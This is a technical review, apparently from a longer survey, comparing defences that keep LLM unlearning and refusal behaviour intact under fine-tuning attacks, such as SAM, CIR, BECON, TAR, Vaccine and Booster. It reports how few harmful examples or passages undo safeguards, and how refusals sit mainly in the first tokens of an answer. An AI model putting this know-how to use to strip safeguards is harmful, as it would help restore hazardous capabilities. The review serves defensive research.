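Other groups have tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) a few times, with mixed results. No other group seems to have tested ILU yet. Papers on several competing methods report stronger protection than either, but their attacks range from one epoch of fine-tuning on 60 passages to 100 epochs on hundreds of sentences.

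### SAM under a much longer attack

Xiao and colleagues ran SAM on Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline for their own method. They split the forget set as Deeb and Roger did, retraining the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and scoring it on the rest. Their cleaned version of WMDP has 203 questions on cybersecurity and 144 on biology, and the forget set contains three short sentences of relevant facts for each question. The attack trains on its share of these sentences for 100 passes. The reported score is the highest ten-pass average in the run, so training for too long doesn't make the defence look better. Accuracy here means the average probability the model gives to the correct answer.

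Besides gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, they used MLP Breaking. This method works on the feed-forward part of each layer, where much factual knowledge seems to sit. If $h_o$ is the original output of that part and $h$ the current one, the loss for each word is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\langle h,\, h_o\rangle}{\lVert h_o\rVert^2}\right).$$

The loss starts at 1 and falls to 0 once the new output is at right angles to the old one. After that its gradient is zero, so it can't diverge as gradient ascent does.

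The table gives accuracy after the attack, in per cent. The original model scores 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology.

| Method | Cyber, without SAM | Cyber, with SAM | Biology, without SAM | Biology, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 48.5 |

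Adding SAM to NPO did not make the unlearning last. On cybersecurity, the models recovered all of the knowledge with or without SAM, and on biology, the model trained with SAM kept about 6 per cent of the unlearning effect.

SAM may still delay relearning after NPO, despite these results. The attack is long enough for a model trained with plain NPO to relearn everything it had unlearned, so a defence that only delays relearning would look useless by the end. Xiao and colleagues show that SAM doesn't stop an attacker who fine-tunes for long enough, which Fan and colleagues' results already suggested.

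Xiao and colleagues say that SAM's gains are inconsistent and often come with a loss of general ability. That is fair, but the results mostly vary between a clear gain and no gain. They compare 18 pairs of models with and without SAM, including some on a third dataset of historical dates and some with a gradient filter. SAM lowers accuracy after the attack in 14 pairs, by more than three points in seven of them, and never raises it by more than two points.

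The relearning gap is misleading here too. On the historical dates, the gap is 18.0 points for plain gradient ascent and 37.9 with SAM, but only because plain gradient ascent had removed less knowledge to begin with. Accuracy after the attack is nearly the same, at 64.0 and 63.7.

Scores throughout the comparison are coarse because a fifth of the questions is only about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so each question is worth 2.4 points on cybersecurity and 3.4 on biology. The row for MLP Breaking with SAM on cybersecurity also has the same five numbers as the row on historical dates, including general ability and accuracy before the attack. One of the two rows must be a copying mistake, and if it is the cybersecurity row, one of SAM's better results is invalid.

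*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also includes NPO with SAM as a baseline. The experiment used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a SAM coefficient of 0.01, and the best of five weights for the retain loss. After benign relearning, accuracy on the forget set rose to 58 per cent. This was a brief check with one configuration, but the result is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that knowledge unlearned by NPO with SAM can still be recovered.

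### Resistance or collapse

A model that can no longer write a sentence will also fail to relearn biology from a short attack, so it looks robust if judged only by its relearning score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tries to distinguish such broken models from robust ones. It measures how much unlearning changed the network's structure on the forgotten material and, separately, on generic material, and then attacks 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

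RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, and an adaptive version of RMU regained 30. This fits well with the gaps of 23 and 26 points that Xiao and colleagues reported for RMU on the same model. The versions whose behaviour on generic material had changed a lot regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

Across the 11 models, those that changed more on the forgotten material tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model can recover only what it has forgotten. The check on generic material is more useful, and it matters for NPO with SAM because that method had already lost much of its general ability before any attack in Fan and colleagues' experiments.

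### Filtering what the forget texts share

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, keep the forget loss unchanged and modify the gradient. Their method, CIR, uses principal component analysis to find directions common to the forget texts and removes them from each update before applying it.

Xiao and colleagues describe this for a single layer that turns an input $a$ into an output $z = Wa$. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to $z$, an ordinary update to $W$ is $-\eta\, g a^\top$. CIR filters both vectors first:

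$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^\top.$$

Here $P_a$ and $P_g$ are projections that remove the shared directions from the input and from the gradient.

Suppose the input is $(10, 0.3)$, where the first number is large for nearly all text and the second is specific to this passage. The filter reduces the input to $(0, 0.3)$, so the update changes only the weights that multiply the second number. The layer's output for another text with the input $(10, 0)$ is therefore unchanged. This explains why CIR does so little damage. With MLP Breaking on cybersecurity, MMLU fell from 65.1 per cent to 61.8 without the filter and only to 65.0 with it.

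The same property slows relearning. An attacker's updates are also built from layer inputs, and they are strongest along the shared directions, where CIR has changed nothing. Xiao and colleagues put this in terms of curvature. If the attacker's data has variance $\alpha_i$ along one input direction and $\beta_j$ along one gradient direction, the attacker's loss has a curvature of about $\alpha_i\beta_j$ in the matching weights. The unlearning left there after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta_r$ is a fraction

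$$e^{-\eta_r\,\alpha_i\,\beta_j\,T}.$$

The effects of the two filters multiply. If each leaves only directions with a tenth of the leading variance, the curvature is at most a hundredth as large, and an attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to reverse the same share of the forgetting. CIR therefore relies on flatness, as SAM does, but achieves it by choosing the directions in which to unlearn rather than by searching for weights where the forget loss is flat.

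Like Xiao and colleagues' theory of recovery, this argument assumes that the attacker's data has the same leading directions as the forget set. Their comparison includes no fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, where that assumption is most doubtful.

### Adding the minor components

Xiao and colleagues based minor component unlearning (MCU) on their theory of recovery. MCU removes the average activation and the dominant components before computing the forget loss. A developer can use MCU and CIR together because MCU works on the loss and CIR works on the gradient.

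| MLP Breaking | Cyber, before attack | Cyber, after | Biology, before attack | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alone | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| with CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. On biology, it halves accuracy after the attack, while MCU alone barely helps. The base method also matters. On cybersecurity, adding CIR to RMU only lowers the score after the attack from 54.6 to 50.5.

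Xiao and colleagues emphasise that adding MCU to CIR cuts the relearning gap on cybersecurity from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Half of that improvement arises because the model with both methods starts at a higher accuracy, 25.9 per cent, than the model with CIR alone, which starts at 20.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding MCU lowers accuracy after the attack, which is what matters to an attacker, by 5.6 points.

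They recognise the problem and also compare models that start at nearly the same accuracy. In this comparison, MCU lowers the score after the attack from 38.9 to 32.6 on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 on biology. But the cybersecurity model with MCU had unlearned for 208 steps and the one without it for 96, so longer unlearning may account for some of the difference. Even a small effect might be enough to explain it, since 6.3 points is fewer than three questions.

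They also chose the number of directions to remove by looking at accuracy after the attack, which slightly overstates how well the method works. On biology, removing two directions gave an accuracy of 36.7 per cent, worse than CIR without MCU, while removing four to 32 gave between 24 and 27 per cent.

CIR with SAM has the best cybersecurity result in the study. It scores 28.5 after the attack, with a gap of 2.3 points, and loses no general ability. This result appears only in an appendix, and the main table omits it and lists the MCU version as the best. The two are effectively tied because the test has only 41 questions. On biology, the MCU version is ahead by five points, or between one and two questions. A developer who wanted to use SAM would therefore do better to combine it with a gradient filter than with NPO.

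Adding SAM to RMU with CIR also helped on biology, lowering accuracy after the attack from 47.6 to 33.0 per cent. The model's MMLU score was 57.2 per cent with SAM and 63.7 per cent without it, so general damage to the model could explain some of the drop in biology accuracy.

CIR and MCU together also did better than CIR alone on two other models. Adding MCU lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack from 30.3 to 24.3 per cent on Gemma 2 9B and from 41.7 to 36.4 per cent on Qwen3 8B. CIR alone was already much stronger on Gemma than on Llama, so the benefit depends a good deal on the model.

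Xiao and colleagues then tried an attacker who also has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Someone who already has the original model has no practical reason to attack, but the test is a sensible way to look for hidden weaknesses in methods that alter activations. The model with CIR and MCU ended at 28.7 per cent on cybersecurity and 28.0 per cent on biology. The model unlearned with gradient ascent recovered completely, ending at 58.6 and 64.7 per cent.

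### A plateau is not a minimum

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) presents BECON, a method meant to slow an attacker's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning follows the slope of a training loss downhill, so BECON tries to make the slope of the attacker's loss nearly zero at the released weights. Most of the paper's experiments concern harmful instructions, but it also applies BECON to unlearning.

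The slope of the attacker's loss is close to zero both at a flat minimum and on a plateau, but the two are opposite situations for the attacker. At a flat minimum, the model already predicts the hazardous text well and has nothing left to learn. On a plateau, the loss is still high, and although much lower values exist further away, the nearby slope is too small to guide fine-tuning towards them.

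Nguyen and colleagues use an inequality to make the same point. Let $L$ be the attacker's loss, $L^*$ its lowest value, and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ the smallest and largest curvatures. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, then

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\max}} \;\le\; L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}.$$

If the gradient has length 0.01 and the smallest curvature is 1, the loss is within 0.00005 of its minimum. If the smallest curvature is 0.00001, the loss could be 5 above its minimum with the same gradient. A small gradient therefore guarantees that the attacker's loss is near its minimum only when no direction is very flat. The loss of a real language model doesn't curve upwards everywhere, so the inequality is only an illustration for such models.

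To create the plateau, BECON takes an imagined attack step of length $\rho$ and penalises how much it would help:

$$\ell_{\text{plateau}}(\theta) = L(\theta) - L\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2.$$

It gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most under that step.

BECON's penalty is very close to SAM. If the forget loss is the attacker's loss $L$ with its sign flipped, the penalty equals the rise in forget loss that SAM trains against, and to a first approximation it is Fan and colleagues' gradient penalty. A flat region where the forget loss is low is then also one where the attacker's loss is high. The two methods differ when used with NPO, because NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, and SAM's penalty shrinks with it. BECON's penalty stays strong as long as the attacker's loss has a slope.

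BECON's other component pushes the opposite way from SAM. It increases the loss's curvature in the directions where it is highest and reduces it where it is lowest, which raises the condition number $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable in the high-curvature direction at learning rates above 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, each step covers a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance in the low-curvature direction, so covering 90 per cent of the initial distance takes about 23,000 steps.

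Computing these curvatures exactly is infeasible for a language model, so BECON splits each batch of text into small groups, computes a gradient for each, and uses the shortest and longest gradients as proxies for the extreme curvatures. Nguyen and colleagues checked one small module of a model with 0.6 billion weights and found that both curvatures moved in the intended direction.

Both components depend on the attacker's choice of optimiser. For example, the loss $5/(1+e^{x-10})$ on a single weight $x$ is nearly 5 at $x = 0$ and falls steeply around $x = 10$. At $x = 0$ the slope is about −0.0002, so plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight by roughly two millionths in its first step. Adam, with the same learning rate, moves it by about 0.01 and reaches the steep part after about 1,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only plain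 gradient descent on the full dataset.

The unlearning experiment combined BECON with NPO on Zephyr-7B and attacked the model with passages from the WMDP biology corpus. Averaged over three runs, forget quality after 60 passages was 0.64 with BECON and 0.37 without it. The original model scores 0.36 and plain NPO scored 0.74 before the attack, so the BECON model still had about three quarters of plain NPO's initial gain in forget quality.

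Fan and colleagues' SAM model scored 0.45 after 60 passages, but this doesn't show that BECON beats SAM, because Nguyen and colleagues cite SAM but did not run it. The two papers report the same scores for plain NPO, both before and after the attack, but again, matching scores at the floor don't show that the attacks were equally strong. Unlearning also ran for 250 steps for BECON's models and 125 for SAM's.

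The more serious gap is that Nguyen and colleagues don't report the unlearned models' general ability, as measured by MMLU, so one can't tell whether BECON made the forgetting durable or damaged the model further. They also don't separate the two components in this test, so it doesn't show whether the condition number matters for unlearning.

### Simulating a whole attack

SAM imagines an attack of one step. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, imagine many. During training, TAR repeatedly fine-tunes the current model as an attacker would, measures how much harmful ability has returned, and changes the starting weights to make that result better for the defender. The objective is

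$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\ell_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

where the average runs over a set of simulated attacks and $\ell_{\text{TR}}$ scores the model after each attack.

Computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through every step of the simulated fine-tuning. TAR avoids this by treating the difference between the attacked weights and the original weights $\theta$ as fixed, so it can compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to $\theta$. SAM uses the same approximation, so TAR resembles SAM with a longer and more realistic perturbation.

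TAR can maximise the entropy of the model's predictions after an attack, instead of the attacker's training loss. That loss has no upper limit, so maximising it risks the same problem as gradient ascent. Entropy is highest when every next word is equally likely, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 words it cannot exceed $\log 32{,}000$, or about 10.4.

Simulating a 50-step attack requires about 50 extra gradients for each update, compared with one for SAM. TAR therefore took five days in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where it did as well as ILU under benign fine-tuning.

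TAR did much worse when Nguyen and colleagues tested it against deliberate attacks on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the protected model on harmful instructions, then used a classifier to flag harmful answers to malicious prompts. After five passes at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the classifier flagged 43 per cent of answers. After 100 passes, it flagged 55 per cent. Five passes at five times the learning rate gave 56 per cent, about the same as training for 20 times as long at the lower rate.

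It isn't clear that this test used TAR at full strength. Nguyen and colleagues trained it in 2.7 hours, whereas Wang and colleagues took about 124. The models and tasks differ, but a factor of 46 is large, and simulating fewer or shorter attacks will probably produce a weaker defence. The test also concerns harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about hazardous biology. BECON, which took 5.7 hours in the same setting, resisted mild attacks for much longer but reached 52.5 per cent after 100 passes.

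The choice of data can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues built new datasets for these tests because the usual ones overlap, with some examples appearing in the defender's training, the attack and the final evaluation. Qi, Wei and colleagues had pointed out this problem in a study of how long such safeguards last. A defence can seem durable because the model has already been trained on some of the test examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests TAR and another defence, SEAM, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

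### Copying the behaviour into a new model

All the methods so far start from weights that once held the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes to leave those weights behind. A developer first unlearns a model in the ordinary way, which hides the knowledge. The developer then creates a second network with random weights and trains it to imitate the first one's predictions. The first model is called the teacher and the new one the student. In a common version of distillation, the student minimises

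$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(k\mid x)}{p_{\text{student}}(k\mid x)}\right],$$

where $k$ runs over possible next words.

The student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs but inherits none of its weights. If the teacher still stores a fact that never affects its predictions, the student cannot learn that fact from the teacher. This comes close to removal in Deeb and Roger's strict sense.

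However, the student can still learn the fact from the teacher's outputs. NPO can make the correct answer much less likely than the wrong ones. If the correct year is 1948 and the teacher gives it almost no probability but spreads the rest evenly over other years, a student that imitates the teacher learns to treat 1948 differently, and fine-tuning might turn that into the answer. A teacher that is uncertain about the year would leak less. The texts could also leak the fact, because in these experiments the student is given the same data that the teacher learned from in pretraining, although it isn't trained to predict that data directly.

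The experiments distil models after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or a method that maximises uncertainty. Some of the models were trained on Korean and English text, and others on arithmetic and English. The student trains for as many steps as the original model did in pretraining. For a large model, this removes the main advantage of unlearning, which is avoiding a second pretraining run.

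Distillation still has one practical advantage over retraining from scratch on clean data. The developer only needs enough hazardous text to run unlearning on the teacher model, and doesn't have to find every hazardous document in a corpus of trillions of words.

### Never teaching it

A developer who has not yet trained the model can remove hazardous documents from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Fine-tuning can't uncover knowledge that the weights never held, so an attacker has to teach it to the model, and fine-tuning on 60 passages will teach little beyond what is in them.

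Filtering has different weaknesses. It can't handle a request that arrives after training, such as an author asking a company to remove a novel. The filter will miss some documents and discard some harmless ones, and a model that knows ordinary biology well may work out part of what the filter removed. An attacker with a good collection of papers can also fine-tune the model on them or paste them into the prompt, since neither unlearning nor filtering removes the model's ability to use text it is given.

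Filtering also provides a benchmark for unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* compares how fast unlearned models relearn the removed material with how fast a model trained on filtered data learns it. If an unlearned model is no faster than the one that never saw the material, unlearning has fully succeeded by this measure.

### Sixty passages or a hundred passes

The headline results for the methods that unlearn an existing model come from very different attacks.

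| Test | Attack data | Amount of training | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (SAM) | Up to 60 passages | One pass, or three passes through 20 | WMDP-Bio questions |
| Wang and colleagues (ILU) | 60 passages | One pass | WMDP questions |
| Nguyen and colleagues (BECON) | Up to 60 passages | 15 updates for 60 passages | WMDP-Bio questions |
| Xiao and colleagues (CIR, MCU) | About 490 sentences on cybersecurity or 350 on biology | 100 passes | Questions on facts left out of the attack |

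Xiao and colleagues' attacker trains the model on about 35,000 sentences on biology, counting repeats, while the others use 60 passages. The true difference is smaller than these counts imply, because a passage from a scientific paper is much longer than a sentence and repeated text restores less knowledge than new text. Their attack is also harder in one respect, because it is scored on facts the attacker never sees. Still, it clearly uses the most training of the four.

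Three of these groups tested NPO with SAM on WMDP, and their results show how much the attack matters. The method kept 90 per cent of its forgetting in Wang and colleagues' test, 24 per cent in Fan and colleagues' and 6 per cent on biology in Xiao and colleagues'. The models and training settings also differed, but a method whose results vary this much can't be ranked against another using one score for each.

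BECON's 0.64 is therefore not comparable with CIR's results. BECON keeps 74 per cent of its forgetting after the first 15 updates. If what remains shrank by the same proportion with every further 15, as it would under the exponential decay in Xiao and colleagues' theory, about 5 per cent would be left after 150 updates, which is still a small fine-tuning run. This extrapolation is rough and could easily be wrong.

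A more useful measure would be the amount of training that undoes half of the forgetting. Interpolating from Fan and colleagues' results gives about 22 passages for plain NPO and 35 for NPO with SAM. For NPO with BECON, it is more than 60. MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU did not reach that point in 100 passages, losing only about 9 per cent of its forgetting on biology and 18 per cent on cybersecurity. Training against each defence until half its forgetting is gone, with the attacker free to choose the learning rate, would make these methods directly comparable.

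## Keeping refusal behaviour through later fine-tuning

A model trained to refuse keeps its knowledge, so fine-tuning can undo the refusal just by changing which requests the model answers. If unlearning had perfectly removed the model's knowledge of virology, for example, an attacker would have to supply that knowledge again.

Preserving refusals and preserving unlearning still look like mathematically similar problems. In both, a developer wants behaviour to survive someone else's training, and several defences for refusals follow the same principle as SAM, which is to simulate the damage in advance.

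### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Deliberate training on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share much further, to 88.8 per cent.

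Part of the reason is that the refusal is in the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answer. Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

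Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_1$ its first token. Then

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1).$$

If safety training reduces the first factor to zero and leaves the second at 1, the harmful answer has probability zero and the model passes every ordinary test. But fine-tuning that restores the first factor restores the whole answer. Yoon and colleagues give a similar account of unlearning, in which training suppresses an answer's phrasing but leaves its content intact.

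It also explains why the damage happens so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two steps, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. The gradients and the changes in the model's predictions were largest at the first tokens.

Qi and colleagues extended safety training beyond the first few tokens of an answer by training the same model on answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This cut the success rate of an attack that supplies the first five tokens of a harmful answer from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. The model's refusals also survived benign fine-tuning better, but harmful fine-tuning could still break them.

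Later work takes this further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preference data in stages and suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the model still represents content as harmful well into a harmful answer so, as with unlearning, its output is a poor guide to its internal representations. The signal is weak in the activations at the answer's own tokens, but clear at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

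### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied the flatness of refusal behaviour by moving the weights of four open chat models in random directions and checking whether the models still refused. Refusals were almost unchanged close to the original weights but collapsed abruptly further out. Peng and colleagues call the region where the models keep refusing a "safety basin". General ability instead declines gradually with distance.

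To measure the basin, they draw a random direction $d$ and rescale its part in each layer $i$ to the size of that layer's weights:

$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,\lVert\theta_i\rVert.$$

A step of $\alpha = 0.1$ then changes every layer by 10 per cent of its norm, which guards against the rescaling problem that Dinh and colleagues raised. At each point, Peng and colleagues give the model 80 harmful prompts and record the percentage $S(\alpha)$ of answers that contain no standard refusal phrase. Their score, VISAGE, is the average margin of safety:

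$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big] \quad\text{over points with } S(\alpha) < 100.$$

The condition on the right excludes every point where the model has stopped refusing altogether. VISAGE therefore measures the depth of the basin and not its width. A basin that ends at $\alpha = 0.1$ could get the same score as one that ends at 0.4, although width seems more relevant to how much fine-tuning a model can undergo and still refuse.

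The evidence that VISAGE predicts damage from fine-tuning is weak. Llama-2-7B-chat has a VISAGE score of 85.3 and Vicuna-7B 73.3 (77.4 in another of the paper's tables). After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama answered 85.2 per cent of 520 harmful prompts and Vicuna 89.2 per cent. The model with the higher score answered fewer, as predicted, but this compares only two models, and both had lost most of their refusals.

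As with Fan and colleagues' loss plots, random directions reveal little about an attack, and Peng and colleagues themselves note that such directions are nearly at right angles to the path of fine-tuning. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Qi and colleagues' six-step attack used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. With Adam, six steps in a model with 7 billion weights cover a distance of at most about

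$$6\times 2\times10^{-5}\times\sqrt{7\times10^9} \approx 10.$$

Assuming a typical weight is around 0.02, the whole weight vector has a length of about 1,700, and the attack moves it by 0.6 per cent of that length. Peng and colleagues take 20 steps along each axis, so over the range used for VISAGE, neighbouring points are about 5 per cent of that length apart. An attack that destroys nearly all refusals could therefore move the weights by much less than the distance between neighbouring points.

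Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of fine-tuning, along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. Each pass through 100 harmful examples moved Llama further along this line, until it left the basin. Mixing in 100 safe examples kept the model inside. They conclude that refusals survive as long as the weights stay in the basin, which is true almost by definition.

### Training against shifted activations

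Vaccine is the closest relative of SAM among the defences for refusals. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations that a model computes for its safety-training prompts. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the output shifts by $\Delta W x$. Vaccine adds such shifts on purpose during safety training:

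$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon).$$

Here $y_i$ is a safe answer to the harmful prompt $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ contains one shift $\epsilon_l$ for the output $e_l$ of each layer. The worst shift comes from the same straight-line approximation as in SAM:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert},$$

where the norm runs over all layers together. Vaccine needs no examples of harmful answers. Its two gradients per step double the time of a step on Llama 2 7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds.

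Huang and colleagues applied Vaccine to that model and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from SST-2, the film-review task, with some replaced by harmful examples. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to new malicious prompts that a classifier flags. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the score was 52.6 after ordinary safety training and 42.8 with Vaccine. At 20 per cent, the scores were 60.0 and 56.6.

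However, the Vaccine model already scored 43.8 before the user's fine-tuning, and the ordinary one scored 48.6 after fine-tuning on clean data. Neither model refused reliably to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether refusals last.

In tests of Vaccine, the direction of the perturbation mattered. Random noise strong enough to have any effect cut accuracy on film reviews to 73.8 per cent and left the harmful score at 56.0. Vaccine's computed perturbations gave a harmful score of 49.0 and an accuracy of 93.6 per cent. In Fan and colleagues' test of unlearning with NPO, by contrast, random noise did as well as SAM.

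### Training against a harmful step

Much the same group followed with a defence that simulates the attack on the weights. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, write $f$ for the loss on safe answers and $h$ for the loss on harmful ones, and minimise

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ would lower the attacker's loss. It has the same form as the plateau penalty that Nguyen and colleagues later used in BECON.

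This penalty is also zero for a model that already gives harmful answers perfectly, so only $f$ keeps the model refusing. Huang and colleagues report that Booster's harmful loss starts relatively low and falls slowly during the attack, while an ordinary model's starts high and falls fast. Booster seems to gain some of its flatness by starting nearer to the harmful answers, and in unlearning, starting nearer would count as a failure.

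The experiments used a different safety dataset from Vaccine's, and this time the ordinary model did refuse harmful requests to begin with. Its harmful score was only 1.3 after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data. The table gives the harmful score of Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on SST-2 with 10 per cent harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
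| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

The ordinary model reaches a score of about 34 after 1,000 examples and Booster after 2,000, so at that level Booster doubles the data an attacker needs. Vaccine increases it by only about a tenth. SAM's simulated step caused a delay similar to Booster's when models relearned biology, which took 1.4 to 1.8 times as much text.

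The benefit also depends on the user's task. Booster lowered the harmful score from 30.7 to 7.1 when harmful data made up 10 per cent of a news-sorting dataset, but only from 40.7 to 36.7 when it made up the same share of AlpacaEval data, which asks for free-form answers to instructions. This is discouraging because instruction data is closer to what many developers use.

Booster computes three gradients per step, so safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and needed 8.5 gigabytes more memory. A company does this training only once, however many customers fine-tune the model afterwards. Booster's sensitivity to its settings is a bigger worry. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the harmful score was 4.7 or 8.3, but at 0.5 it was 72.4, far worse than the 31.8 without the penalty. Fifty harmful examples were enough to simulate the attack, with a score of 5.1, while 20 gave 54.0. Fang and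 colleagues found a similarly abrupt deterioration when they raised the radius in SARE.

### What later tests found

Nguyen and colleagues tested Booster and Vaccine against a longer attack, fine-tuning the protected models on harmful instructions for up to 100 passes. Booster's harmful score rose from 1.4 after five passes to 51.9 after 100. Vaccine ended at 59.4, the highest of all the defences they compared. Booster scored slightly lower than BECON at five of the six training lengths, but BECON did better at five of six learning rates. BECON adds a second component to much the same penalty, so that component can't be contributing much against long attacks at a fixed learning rate.

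These comparisons are hard to trust because the results depend on how each method's settings are tuned. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) searched for the best settings and chose a radius of 20 for Vaccine, twice the largest value compared in the original paper. For Booster it chose a step of 0.02, a fifth of the original default. The paper also introduces PATCHER, which strengthens the simulated attack, and reports that it gives a lower attack success rate than the baselines on three benchmarks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that badly chosen settings can make Vaccine or Booster fail. It adds that most tests draw the harmful data for attack and defence from the same distribution.

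Small comparisons are noisy too. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same configuration kept 20 and 40 per cent of their refusals after an attack. That difference is as large as the one between the Booster model, which kept 50 per cent, and the Vaccine model, which kept 30 per cent.

Some successors mainly reduce the computing resources needed. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) points out that Vaccine has to store activations, gradients and shifts for every layer, and perturbs only selected layers. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defences, reproduced one of Targeted Vaccine's results, in which a model fine-tuned on data with 10 per cent harmful examples gave harmful answers 7 per cent of the time.

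### Protecting refusals during the fine-tuning itself

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers has a further option, since it chooses the training method. It can then protect the opening tokens directly. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's pull on the weights is multiplied by

$$\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\beta_t}},$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the original aligned model. This is the mirror image of the brake in NPO, since the pull weakens as a token becomes more likely.

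The method sets $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for all later tokens. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was before, the token's gradient is 2 per cent of its size under ordinary fine-tuning if it is one of the second to fifth tokens, and 89 per cent if it comes later.

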